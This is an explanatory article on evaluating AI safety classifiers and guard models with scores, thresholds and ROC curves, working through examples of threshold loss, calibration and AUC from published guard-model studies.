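# Threshold choice and ranking quality: comparing safety classifiers across datasets with ROC curves

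## What do a score, a threshold and a ROC curve each measure?

A safety classifier is a model that labels prompts, responses or posts as harmful or benign. Chatbot developers use one to stop harmful requests before they reach the chatbot or to check its replies, and online platforms run them on users' posts. Nearly all work in two steps. The classifier first gives the text a score, a number that is higher the more likely the text is to be harmful. It then flags the text if the score is above a cut-off, called the threshold.

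The classifier can let a harmful text through (a miss, or false negative) or flag a benign one (a false alarm, or false positive). Lowering the threshold produces fewer misses but more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

A classifier can do badly on a dataset for two different reasons. Its scores may put harmful and benign texts in a poor order, in which case no threshold will work well, or the order may be fine but the threshold may be wrong for that dataset. Accuracy at one threshold is not enough to distinguish these problems. People use the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve to separate them because it plots the classifier's performance at every threshold.

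### Where the score comes from

Guard models are language models trained to judge text. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model to begin its output with either "safe" or "unsafe", each a single token (the unit of text that a language model produces). Before producing a token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The score is the probability assigned to "unsafe".

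A common refinement is to ignore the rest of the vocabulary. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) takes the logits of the two label tokens, meaning the raw numbers from which the model computes probabilities, and normalises over those two alone:

$$p_U = \frac{e^{\ell_U}}{e^{\ell_U} + e^{\ell_S}}$$

Here $\ell_U$ is the logit for "unsafe" and $\ell_S$ the logit for "safe". With logits of 2.0 and 0.5 respectively, the score is about 0.82. The verdict is usually the more likely word. For example, *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) counts a response as safe if the probability of "safe" exceeds that of "unsafe". This is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5 on the relative probability, which was not chosen for any particular dataset.

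Papers compute the score in slightly different ways. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, a guard model for Taiwanese usage, take the full-vocabulary probability of whichever word the model printed. They use it directly if the word was "unsafe" and subtract it from 1 if the word was "safe", so in the second case any probability on other tokens counts towards harm. If one prompt gets 0.50 on "unsafe" and 0.45 on "safe", and another gets 0.45 and 0.48, the TWGuard method scores them 0.50 and 0.52, while the two-token method scores them 0.53 and 0.48. The two methods therefore rank the prompts in opposite orders. A well-trained guard model should leave very little probability on other words, so the effect is probably tiny in practice. Still, anyone comparing two datasets should compute the score the same way on both.

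An activation probe is a much smaller classifier. It computes a weighted sum $w \cdot h + b$ from a language model's internal state $h$, a long list of numbers, as the model reads or writes. A logistic function can then map the sum to a value between 0 and 1. *PGuard* (2026) describes a similar classifier that reads the model's hidden state at each token and flags the position when the probability of a harm category reaches that category's threshold. Its thresholds differ between queries and responses, and between text and images. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) applies a logistic function to a weighted sum of prompt features and refuses when the "unsafe" probability reaches 0.43, a value chosen on 348 development examples. A second threshold of 0.35 catches more harmful prompts. These thresholds are meaningful only for that classifier and the data used to develop it.

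Moderation models, the older tools for filtering posts, usually give one score per category. The version of OpenAI's moderation service that Inan and colleagues tested had eleven categories, including hate, self-harm and violence. They used the highest category score as the overall score, so a post with 0.10 for hate and 0.35 for violence scores 0.35. Microsoft's Azure service was harder to handle because it rates severity as a whole number from 0 to 6. They also prompted GPT-4 to act as a moderator, but it returned no score.

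### What accuracy mixes together

The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items that it flags. Each threshold produces one such pair on a given dataset, the operating point. Prevalence is the share of items in the dataset that are harmful. Accuracy, the share of all items that the classifier gets right, follows from these:

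$$\text{accuracy} = \text{prevalence} \times \text{TPR} + (1 - \text{prevalence}) \times (1 - \text{FPR})$$

Chu and colleagues tested Llama-Guard-3-8B, before fine-tuning it, on 665 Taiwanese prompts, of which 133 (20%) were harmful. The model missed 58 of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 14 of the 532 benign ones. Its TPR is therefore 75/133, or 0.564, and its FPR is 14/532, or 0.026. Its accuracy is 0.2 × 0.564 + 0.8 × 0.974, or 0.892.

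A classifier that never flags anything would have an accuracy of 0.80 on the same prompts, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Accuracy also depends heavily on the proportion of harmful prompts. In the larger pool from which Chu and colleagues drew their test set, 7.18% of prompts were harmful. If the two rates stayed the same, accuracy would be 0.944 at that prevalence and 0.769 on an even split, though the classifier would still miss 44% of harmful prompts in both cases.

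Prevalence is easy to correct for. The dependence of TPR and FPR on the threshold is a harder problem, and an old one. The University of Virginia Library's *ROC Curves and AUC for Models Used for Binary Classification* traces the ROC curve to the Second World War, when it was used to assess how well radio operators told real radar signals from noise. In the 1950s, psychologists adopted the idea as signal detection theory, which separates an observer's sensitivity from their criterion, the strength of evidence they require before answering yes. In an example from Wixted (2026), *Signal Detection Theory*, two people score 84% and 74% on a memory test. If memory strengths follow two bell curves of equal spread, both people can tell old faces from new equally well, and the second scores lower only because they answer "old" more readily.

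### Building the curve by hand

The table lists ten invented prompts, five harmful and five benign, sorted from highest score to lowest. The last two columns give the rates when the threshold is just below that row's score, so the classifier flags that row's prompt and every prompt above it.

| Prompt | Truth | Score | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a phishing email aimed at bank customers | harmful | 0.97 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
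| Asks how to get a weapon past airport security | harmful | 0.91 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Asks how to kill a Python process | benign | 0.84 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Asks for messages to harass a former partner | harmful | 0.62 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Asks for a forged prescription | harmful | 0.41 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix | benign | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Hides a harmful request inside a play script | harmful | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
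| Asks for a summary of a crime novel | benign | 0.09 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Asks about a tax deadline | benign | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Asks for a bread recipe | benign | 0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The ROC curve plots FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. When the threshold is above 0.97, the classifier flags nothing, so both rates are zero and the curve begins at the bottom left corner. As the threshold drops past each item, TPR rises by one fifth and the curve moves up if the item is harmful, while FPR rises by one fifth and the curve moves right if it is benign. Here the steps go up, up, right, up, up, right, up, and then right three times to the top right corner, where the classifier flags everything.

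Moving the threshold from 0.60 to 0.45 changes nothing because no score lies between them, so there is no need to try every threshold. Flach (2007) says in *UAI’07 tutorial on ROC analysis* that only k + 1 thresholds matter for k items, which makes eleven here. One of them is the familiar 0.5, which falls between the fourth and fifth rows and gives a TPR of 0.6, an FPR of 0.2 and an accuracy of 0.7.

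With a perfect ranking, the curve would go straight up the left edge and then along the top. If the scores carried no information, harmful and benign items would appear at the same rate down the list, and the curve would roughly follow the diagonal. The curve for these ten prompts lies between the two. It falls below the perfect curve because, as the table shows, the Python question ranks above three harmful prompts and the question about cleaners ranks above one.

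### Counting pairs

The area under the curve, or AUC (AUROC in some papers), summarizes the plot in one number. Each step to the right adds a strip one fifth wide and as tall as the TPR at that point. The heights are 0.4, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 4.2, so the AUC is a fifth of that, or 0.84.

The same number can be calculated without a plot. Pairing every harmful prompt with every benign one gives 25 pairs, and the number is the fraction of pairs in which the harmful prompt has the higher score. The phishing and airport prompts each score higher than all five benign ones. The harassment and prescription prompts each score lower than the Python question but higher than the other four. The play script scores higher than three. The total is 21 out of 25, or 0.84.

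It is no coincidence. The strip that belongs to a benign prompt is as tall as the share of harmful prompts that outscore it, so adding up strips is the same as adding up won pairs. Where a harmful and a benign item have the same score, the convention is to count half a win:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_H > s_B) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_H = s_B)$$

where $s_H$ is the score of a random harmful item and $s_B$ that of a random benign one. On the plot, such a tie shows up as a sloping segment, because the threshold passes both items at the same moment. Statisticians knew this count before machine learning took it over: as *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* notes, it corresponds one-to-one to the Wilcoxon statistic, from a standard test of whether one group tends to have larger values than another.

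The AUC measures ranking quality, which is how well the scores place harmful prompts above benign ones. An AUC of 0.84 does not mean that the classifier gets 84% of prompts right. On the ten prompts above, the best accuracy at any threshold is 80%. The AUC also gives equal weight to every false-positive rate, including rates too high for any deployment.

### What leaves the curve unchanged

The ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores. Replacing each score $s$ by $g(s)$, where $g$ is any strictly increasing function, preserves that order, so the curve and its AUC stay the same. A guard model therefore gets the same curve whether its score is the relative probability from the formula above or the difference $\ell_U - \ell_S$, which runs from minus infinity to infinity, because each is an increasing function of the other.

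The University of Virginia Library's tutorial gives an extreme example in which two models predict which of six houses will flood. One gives 0.51 to the three houses that flooded and 0.49 to the three that did not. The other spreads its predictions from 0.99 down to 0.01 in the right order. Both have an AUC of 1, so a high AUC is not evidence of calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

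Rescaling the scores can change a classifier's results at a fixed threshold without changing its AUC. If we halve every score in the table of ten prompts and leave the threshold at 0.5, the classifier flags nothing, because the top score is now 0.485. TPR falls to zero and accuracy drops from 0.7 to 0.5, but the AUC is still 0.84. Something similar can happen when the same classifier is used on two datasets, if items in one tend to get lower scores across the board. Its results at a fixed threshold can differ even when the ROC curves match, because each curve depends only on the order of scores within its own dataset.

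Rescaling scores is sure to preserve their ranking only if the same strictly increasing function is applied to every item. If a moderation model reports the largest of several category scores, rescaling the hate score alone can change which category supplies the maximum, and that can reorder the posts. Rounding is not strictly increasing, and coarse rounding creates ties between items that had different scores.

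The ROC curve also doesn't depend on prevalence, the share of prompts that are harmful. If each benign prompt appeared nine times in the table, prevalence would fall from 50% to 10%. At the 0.5 threshold, TPR would still be 0.6 and FPR 0.2, and neither rate would change at any other threshold, so the curve would stay the same. But accuracy at the 0.5 threshold would rise from 0.7 to 0.78.

Many papers on guard models report a different area. Inan and colleagues use the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, where precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful. Unlike the ROC curve, precision depends on prevalence. With the nine copies, it falls from 0.75 to 0.25 at the 0.5 threshold. Llama Guard's AUPRC was 0.945 on prompts from its own test set and 0.626 on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real conversations between users and chatbots. Some gap would appear even if the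 two ROC curves were identical, because the datasets differ in prevalence, so these results alone don't show that ToxicChat is much harder to rank. About 48% of the prompts that Inan and colleagues annotated for their own dataset were harmful, whereas Chu and colleagues describe their 7.18% as comparable to ToxicChat's rate. Random scores would get an AUPRC of roughly the prevalence, so about 0.48 on the first dataset and 0.07 on ToxicChat.

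### Classifiers that return only a verdict

A classifier that outputs only a label has no threshold to move, so a dataset yields one operating point for it. A classifier with three labels yields two. Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team, sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. Chu and colleagues evaluated it in a strict mode, which counts "controversial" as harmful, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe. Strict mode caught more harmful text and had an FPR of 0.039, about three times that of loose mode. Azure's seven severity levels allow six thresholds. A few points like these are useful, but they leave most of the ROC curve unknown.

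Software will draw a curve anyway. Given verdicts coded as 0 and 1, the standard packages plot the single operating point, join it by straight lines to the two corners, and report the area underneath. The area is a triangle plus a trapezoid, and it simplifies to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{FPR} \cdot \text{TPR} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{FPR})(\text{TPR} + 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{TPR} + 1 - \text{FPR})$$

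which is balanced accuracy, the accuracy that the classifier would have at a prevalence of one half. For Llama-Guard-3-8B on the Taiwanese prompts it is the 0.769 from earlier.

Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, derives the same result by counting pairs. In his example, a yes/no test is right on 50 of 85 positive cases and 52 of 84 negative ones. The chance that a random positive strictly outranks a random negative is 0.588 × 0.619, or 0.364. Another 48% of the pairs are ties, and counting each tie as half a win gives 0.604, the average of 0.588 and 0.619. Most of the software he tried gave 0.604, but Stata gave either 0.604 or 0.364 on the same data, depending on the command.

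His main complaint is that the straight lines imply the test could run at any of the error rates along them, when only one has been observed. One could reach the points in between by randomizing, for instance by flagging a random third of the items that the classifier passed, but a moderation team would probably not want to do this.

A more serious problem for comparing datasets is that an AUC computed from verdicts depends on the threshold, which AUC is meant to avoid. If we keep only the ten prompts' verdicts at a threshold of 0.5, the harmful prompt ranks higher in 12 of the 25 pairs, ties in 11 and ranks lower in 2. With each tie counted as half, the "AUC" is 17.5/25, or 0.70, down from 0.84. With verdicts at 0.4, it would be 0.80. The classifier's ranking of the prompts is the same throughout, so a low AUC computed from verdicts may have nothing to do with how well the classifier ranks.

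## Why can accuracy be low at the default threshold when the ranking is good?

Accuracy has the same weakness as an AUC computed from verdicts, because both measure the classifier and its threshold together. A simple model of the scores shows how much the threshold alone can lower accuracy.

### Two bell curves

Suppose the scores of benign items follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of harmful items follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. In signal detection theory, the distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations, is called d-prime, or $d'$, so here $d' = 2$.

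The AUC follows from $d'$. If we subtract a random benign score from a random harmful one, the difference is also normal, with mean $d'$ and variance 2, because the two variances add up. The harmful item outscores the benign one whenever the difference is positive, so

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. With $d' = 2$ the AUC is 0.921, which most people would call a good ranking.

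For accuracy we also need a threshold $t$. If there are as many harmful items as benign ones,

$$A(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi(t) + \Phi(d' - t)\right]$$

The first term is the share of benign items below the threshold and the second is the share of harmful items above it. The table gives the result at five thresholds.

| Threshold | TPR | FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.999 | 0.841 | 57.9% |
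| 0 | 0.977 | 0.500 | 73.9% |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.159 | 84.1% |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.023 | 73.9% |
| 3 | 0.159 | 0.001 | 57.9% |

Accuracy peaks at a threshold of 1, where the two bell curves cross, because items scoring above that point are more likely to be harmful and items scoring below it are more likely to be benign. If the default threshold is 3, the classifier misses 84% of harmful items and its accuracy is only 57.9%. A threshold of −1 gives the same accuracy because the classifier then flags 84% of benign items. The AUC is 0.921 in every row.

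### How much of the shortfall is threshold loss

At a threshold of 3, accuracy is about 42 points short of 100%. Moving the threshold to 1 would recover about 26 of them. These 26 points are the threshold loss, which is the best accuracy any single threshold achieves on the dataset minus the accuracy at the threshold in use. The other 16 points are lost even at the best threshold because the two groups of scores overlap, and only a classifier whose scores separate the groups better could recover them.

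Subtracting accuracy from AUC instead would overstate how much of the shortfall is due to the threshold. Even at the best threshold, accuracy in this example is 8 points below the AUC, because picking the more harmful of two items is easier than judging one item alone. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, calculate that under the two-normal model this gap is about 8 points for any AUC between 0.77 and 0.90.

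Their experiments show threshold loss in real models. They tested fourteen open models that read images and text, with 0.5 to 9.7 billion parameters. Each model was given a photograph and a user's request, and its score was the relative probability of "UNSAFE" against "SAFE". In one pair of cases, the user asks for camera settings to photograph moving trains. One photograph shows a rail yard from above, and the other was taken by someone standing on the track. Qwen3.5-2B gave the first a score of 8.5% and the second 26.9%. It correctly scored the more dangerous scene higher, but both scores are under 50%, so it labelled both scenes safe.

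On all 1,200 cases in that part of the benchmark, Qwen3.5-2B had an AUC of 0.859 and an accuracy of 69.8%. The best single threshold would have raised accuracy to 79.0%. The default threshold therefore caused about 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, and overlapping scores caused the other 21. This split is probably more typical than the one in the invented example.

Comparing models by accuracy at their default thresholds can also put them in the wrong order. On HoliSafe, another benchmark in the same study, InternVL3.5-2B had a much higher AUC than Qwen3.5-0.8B (0.850 against 0.762), but its balanced accuracy was only 56.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing, while Qwen3.5-0.8B's was 72.1%. If the scores for each class were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.850 would allow a balanced accuracy of 76.8%, so the default threshold may be lowering InternVL3.5-2B's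 result by about 20 points.

The same calculation gives Qwen3.5-0.8B a best possible accuracy of 69.3%, but it achieved 72.1% without any tuning, so its scores evidently don't follow two equal bell curves. The two-normal model is useful for explaining threshold loss, but measuring that loss requires the actual scores.

Even with the actual scores, choosing the best threshold on the test data makes the classifier look more accurate than it is, because that threshold is fitted partly to chance features of the sample. For the ten invented prompts in the previous section, accuracy was 70% at a threshold of 0.5 and 80% at the best threshold. This threshold loss of 10 points is due to a single prompt, the request for a forged prescription, which scored 0.41. With another ten prompts, the loss might have been zero or 20 points.

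The bias shrinks as the sample grows. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured it for a medical questionnaire by repeatedly drawing samples from a large pool of patients and choosing the best cut-off in each. The sensitivity (the medical name for TPR) at the chosen cut-off was on average 6.4 percentage points too high with 100 patients and 1.8 points too high with 1,000. To avoid this bias, Barrios and Barrios also report a version of threshold loss that chooses the threshold on half of the data and measures accuracy on the other half.

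### How a default ends up in the wrong place

One cause is the share of harmful items in the training data. A classifier trained to give accurate probabilities has to take into account how common harm was in the examples it learned from. In the two-normal model, the log-odds of harm for an item with raw score $x$ (the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm) are

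$$z = 2x - 2 + \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the prevalence in training. The first part is the evidence from the item itself, and the last term is the starting point before seeing it. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to $z = 0$. If half of the training items were harmful, the last term vanishes and the 0.5 threshold falls at $x = 1$, the best place for an evenly split test set. If only 1.8% were harmful, the last term is −4 and the 0.5 threshold falls at $x = 3$.

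The bad default threshold of 3 in the worked example is therefore what a perfectly calibrated classifier would have if 1.8% of its training data was harmful. On traffic with the same prevalence, 3 is the best threshold and accuracy is 98.4%. On a benchmark that is half harmful, the same classifier with the same threshold gets 57.9%. Threshold loss always depends on the proportion of harmful items. At a prevalence of 10%, the best threshold is about 2.1. Accuracy is then only 1.5 points below its maximum at a threshold of 3, but 8.9 points below at a threshold of 1, which was the best on the even split.

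*MIRROR* (2026) reports an extreme case, a radiology model tested on 12,000 studies with 14 possible findings, each present in 0.2% to 17.5% of cases. At a threshold of 0.5, the model never reported 11 of the 14. One of those 11 had a prevalence of 2.7% and an AUC of 0.830, so the model usually scored studies with that finding higher than studies without it, but never high enough to report it.

A second cause is a difference in policy between the classifier and the dataset. A classifier trained to flag only detailed instructions for violence may give moderate scores to vague threats. If the dataset labels vague threats as harmful, a lower threshold could make the classifier agree with the labels, as long as it already scores those threats above harmless text. It's less clear that this works when the dataset covers kinds of harm that the classifier's policy leaves out. Hu (2026) gives an example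 in *Safety-Flag*, where Google's ShieldGemma, whose policy covers four types of harm, missed 50.2% of harmful items and flagged only 3.8% of benign ones. A lower threshold would catch more harmful items, but those outside the policy may score no higher than ordinary questions, in which case the ranking is also poor.

Scores can also shift when the text changes. If all the scores in the worked example dropped by 2 while the threshold stayed at 1, the benign mean would be −2 and the harmful mean 0. Accuracy would again be 57.9%, because only the distance between the scores and the threshold matters. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) report a similar shift. They trained a Polish safety classifier to detect five categories of harm and tested an early version on Gadzi Język, a set of 520 adversarial prompts written in a different style from most of the training text. The average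 score for self-harm prompts was 0.27, compared with 0.81 for self-harm texts in the validation data, but the AUC for that category was still 0.94. For sexual content, the average fell from 0.78 to 0.21, with an AUC of 0.93.

Górski and colleagues measure the damage in F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over the five categories. It was 0.178 with every threshold at 0.5 and 0.603 with the best threshold for each category. They chose those thresholds on the test prompts themselves, so 0.603 is too generous, though sampling luck could hardly explain most of a gap that size. The threshold was not the only problem, either. The average score for crime fell too, from 0.83 to 0.19, but here the AUC was only 0.72. (Only 15 of the 520 prompts were not about crime, so that AUC is itself uncertain.)

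The same study shows how a default threshold can distort a comparison between classifiers. The final version of Baszta, with tuned thresholds, had an average F1 of 0.699 on held-out prompts, while the published score for Sójka at the default threshold of 0.5 was 0.619. When Górski and colleagues tuned both classifiers on the same data, Sójka scored 0.782 and Baszta 0.712. Baszta's original lead came from tuning only one of the two classifiers. Neither lead is strong evidence that one classifier is better, because the whole benchmark has only four vulgar prompts.

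Even the wording of the prompt can change the scores. Barrios and Barrios gave Qwen3.5-2B differently worded versions of a safety instruction, and its threshold loss ranged from 1.5 to 10.3 points. With this many influences, it isn't surprising that the best threshold varies between datasets. For the prompt-attack detector in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), it ranged from 0.01 to 0.73.

### Overconfidence is a different problem

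Overconfident classifiers give probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1. The standard remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds $z$ of every item by the same positive number $T$, the temperature. Another possible correction is to add the same constant $b$ to every item's log-odds. With $\sigma$ for the logistic function, which turns log-odds back into a probability, the two new scores are

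$$p_T = \sigma\!\left(\frac{z}{T}\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_b = \sigma(z + b)$$

Dividing the log-odds $z$ by a positive number and adding a constant $b$ to $z$ each give a strictly increasing function of the old score, so neither changes the ROC curve. Division also leaves decisions at 0.5 unchanged, because it never changes the sign of $z$. Adding $b$, however, moves every item whose log-odds lie between 0 and $-b$ to the other side of the 0.5 threshold.

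The two train photographs have scores of 8.5% and 26.9%, or log-odds of about −2.4 and −1.0. A temperature of 3 raises the scores to 31% and 42%, which are closer to 50% but still label both scenes safe. Adding 1.5 to the original log-odds instead gives 29% and 62%, which makes both labels correct. In general, adding $b$ to the log-odds and keeping the threshold at $z = 0$ is the same as keeping the scores and moving the threshold to $-b$. For example, adding 4 would repair the classifier trained at 1.8% prevalence, and so would moving its threshold to $z = -4$.

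*Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) confirms the point about temperature by comparing three versions of the same predictions, including an overconfident one and an underconfident one. The quality of the probabilities differed, but the ranking was identical and accuracy at 0.5 was 0.769 for all three.

Overconfidence matters at thresholds other than 0.5. An item with a score of 0.98 passes a threshold of 0.9, but scaling with a temperature of 9 lowers its score to 0.61, which does not pass. Anyone who changes the temperature has to convert the threshold too. Overconfidence also makes thresholds awkward to adjust by hand. If nearly all scores are below 0.01 or above 0.99, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 changes almost no classifications, and useful thresholds may need several decimal places.

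This probably explains an odd result in the Baszta study. Górski and colleagues found that fitting a temperature for each category before choosing its threshold raised average F1 by almost 10 points compared with choosing thresholds alone. In principle that is impossible, because any rule that uses a temperature and a threshold is equivalent to some threshold on the original scores. But the thresholds they list are all multiples of 0.025, which suggests that they searched a coarse grid. For crime, they chose a temperature of 4.3 and a threshold of 0.025, which is equivalent to a threshold of roughly 0.00000014 on the original scale, far below any value on such a grid. That amounts to flagging everything, which scores well on a benchmark where 97% of prompts are about crime, but the same setting also flagged every safe text they tried. The temperature seems to have helped only by letting the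 search include very low thresholds.

Poor calibration is often blamed when a detector ranks prompts well but classifies them badly. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) gives this explanation for detectors that separated attacks from benign prompts reasonably well overall but did poorly at very low false-positive rates. The explanation works if the thresholds were chosen on other data and didn't suit the test prompts. But if they were set to give, say, a 1% FPR on the test prompts themselves, a low TPR is a property of the ROC curve, and rescaling the scores can't improve it.

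### When ranking and accuracy move in opposite directions

A change to a classifier can improve its ranking and worsen its accuracy, or the reverse. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, that read ordinary language like a chatbot but return a choice or a probability instead of text. They asked each model for the probability that a post was harmful and flagged the post if the probability was above 0.5. They then repeated the test with precedents, which were the five posts in the dataset most similar to the one being judged, shown to the model with their correct labels.

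The table gives Laya's results on two datasets. ModerationBench has 3,689 posts from the social network Bluesky, with pictures replaced by written descriptions. The HateXplain subset has 14,123 posts labelled offensive or normal. The FPRs are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Dataset | Precedents | AUC | Accuracy | F1 | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModerationBench | no | 0.658 | 62.2% | 46.7% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
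| ModerationBench | yes | 0.723 | 50.5% | 53.8% | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| HateXplain | no | 0.604 | 56.1% | 57.3% | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| HateXplain | yes | 0.515 | 43.3% | 59.3% | 0.98 | 0.97 |

On ModerationBench, the precedents improved Laya's ranking but lowered its accuracy by almost 12 points. They raised the scores of harmful and harmless posts alike, so Laya flagged about 77% of posts instead of 41%, although only 30% were harmful. The default threshold was now too low for the better ranking to improve accuracy. Mazzoni and Failla repeated the experiment with two other programs writing the picture descriptions, and accuracy with precedents was again only about 50 to 52%.

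We can put a lower limit on the threshold loss here without seeing the scores. A threshold high enough to flag nothing would be right for the 70.0% of posts in this dataset that are safe, and the best threshold must do at least as well. The threshold loss was therefore at least 7.8 points without precedents and at least 19.5 with them. Laya was less accurate than no moderation at all in both conditions, which is also a reason not to be too impressed by an AUC of 0.723.

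HateXplain shows the reverse problem. With precedents, the AUC fell to 0.515, so the ranking was barely better than chance, but F1 rose by 2 points. Laya flagged 97.4% of the posts. About 42% of all the posts are offensive, so a classifier that flagged every post would have an F1 of 59.2%, almost the same as Laya's 59.3%. F1 doesn't count benign posts that are correctly passed, so it can be high even when the threshold is much too low.

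A threshold high enough to flag nothing would have recovered all 13 points of accuracy that Laya lost on HateXplain, because about 58% of the posts are not offensive. But Laya's ranking was so close to chance that probably no threshold would have done much better. On ModerationBench, Jev's AUC and accuracy both rose with precedents, from 0.902 to 0.940 and from 84.4% to 87.4% respectively.

### What error rates reveal about a model

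Many evaluations report only error rates at the default threshold. Hu built the Safety-Flag benchmark to separate the two kinds of error. It contains about 1,400 items, 198 to 200 from each of seven existing safety datasets, split almost evenly between harmful and benign. Six general-purpose language models, four guard models and three further models included for reference judged all or most of the items. The general-purpose models answered a multiple-choice question in which (A) meant flag and (B) meant do not flag. The relative probability of the two letters is the score, and the models' answers correspond to a threshold of 0.5.

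Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and missed only 8% of the harmful ones, for an accuracy of 53.6%. OLMo-2-7B erred in the other direction, flagging 10% of benign items and missing 54% of harmful ones, for an accuracy of 67.8%. Their errors seem to match the top and bottom rows of the two-normal table, at least in direction.

All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Hu found an average confidence of 94% and an average accuracy of 74% across the models. Temperature scaling reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy, known as expected calibration error, by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Llama-3.1-8B needed the highest temperature, 9.0, and its calibration error fell from 0.368 to 0.118. No decisions changed, as follows from the algebra, so Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 85% of benign items after the correction, but with less confidence.

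Hu concludes that since neither temperature scaling nor sending uncertain items to human reviewers changes a model's false alarms and misses, "the choice of model is what sets that profile". This is true only while the threshold is fixed. Adding a constant to the log-odds of (A) would give Llama-3.1-8B fewer false alarms and more misses, and a large enough constant of the right sign would make any of these models flag everything or nothing. The advice to prefer OLMo-2-7B when harmful content makes up 5% of traffic or less also depends on the fixed threshold, because OLMo-2-7B does well there by flagging so little. Another model with a higher threshold might do better still, and comparing the models at their default thresholds can't rule that out.

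One of Hu's checks shows that the balance between false alarms and misses can change sharply without any change to the model. It used XSTest, a dataset of harmless prompts that sound dangerous and harmful counterparts. Swapping the two answer letters, so that (B) meant flag, cut Llama-3.1-8B's false alarms from 97% to 33% and raised its misses from zero to 3%, so accuracy rose from about 52% to 82%. For OLMo-2-7B on a dataset of moral judgements, the swap cut the miss rate from 80% to 2% but raised the false-alarm rate from 3% to 73%. Hu attributes such reversals to a bias towards one answer position and keeps the order fixed when comparing models.

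On the WildGuard dataset, swapping the letters lowered both of Llama-3.1-8B's error rates, false alarms from 68% to 36% and misses from 21% to 12%. A bias towards one letter can't fully explain this. Such a bias would act much like a constant added to every score, so changing it would be like moving the threshold, which can only trade one kind of error for the other. Unless the drop in misses was luck, the new order also helped the model rank the prompts.

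So does Llama-3.1-8B rank badly, or does it have a good ranking and a terrible threshold? The error rates can't settle this, because they give a single point on the ROC curve. The curve never falls from left to right, which puts some limits on the area:

$$\text{TPR}\,(1 - \text{FPR}) \;\le\; \text{AUC} \;\le\; 1 - \text{FPR}\,(1 - \text{TPR})$$

The AUC is lowest if the curve stays at zero until it reaches the known point's FPR, rises to that point, and then runs flat to the right edge. It is highest if the curve starts at the known point's height, stays flat until that point, and then jumps to 1. If we treat Llama-3.1-8B's average rates (TPR 0.923, FPR 0.848) as if they came from one dataset, its AUC could be anything from 0.14 to 0.93.

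The two-normal model would narrow this down to one value. Under its assumptions, $d'$ equals $\Phi^{-1}(\text{TPR}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})$, which is 0.40 here and implies an AUC of 0.61. This estimate depends on the assumed shape of the score distributions. For Laya with precedents on ModerationBench, the same calculation gives an AUC of 0.82, but the measured value was 0.723.

Safety-Flag includes a different kind of ranking measure, which sorts items by the model's confidence and checks whether the mistakes are concentrated among the least confident answers. Llama-3.1-8B also came last on this measure, but a misplaced threshold alone can cause that. In the worked example with a threshold of 3, a typical harmful item scores 2, one standard deviation below the threshold, so the classifier wrongly passes it with some confidence. Hu reports no AUC, but has released every model's decision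 and confidence for each item. For models that expose the probabilities of the two letters, these data are enough to draw the ROC curves.

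## How do ROC curves show whether one dataset is harder than another?

To find out whether one dataset is harder than another for a particular classifier, we can draw a ROC curve for each dataset and compare the two. This takes four steps:

1. Freeze the classifier, including its prompt and the rule that turns its output into a score, and score every item in both datasets.
2. Draw one curve per dataset, using only that dataset's own harmful and benign items.
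3. Mark the point on each curve that corresponds to the default threshold.
4. Choose several false-positive rates and compare the two true-positive rates at each of them.

The curves show how well the classifier ranks each dataset, and the marked points show how well the default threshold suits it.

Comparing TPRs at the same FPR usually requires a different threshold for each dataset, because their benign items score differently. The TPR at an FPR of 5% is the share of a dataset's harmful items that score above the threshold exceeded by 5% of its benign items. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, thresholds that flagged 5% of benign items in UnsafeBench's training split flagged 16% to 17% of those in HoliSafe, averaged over seven models, so HoliSafe would need higher thresholds to reach an FPR of 5%.

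### A harder dataset with higher accuracy

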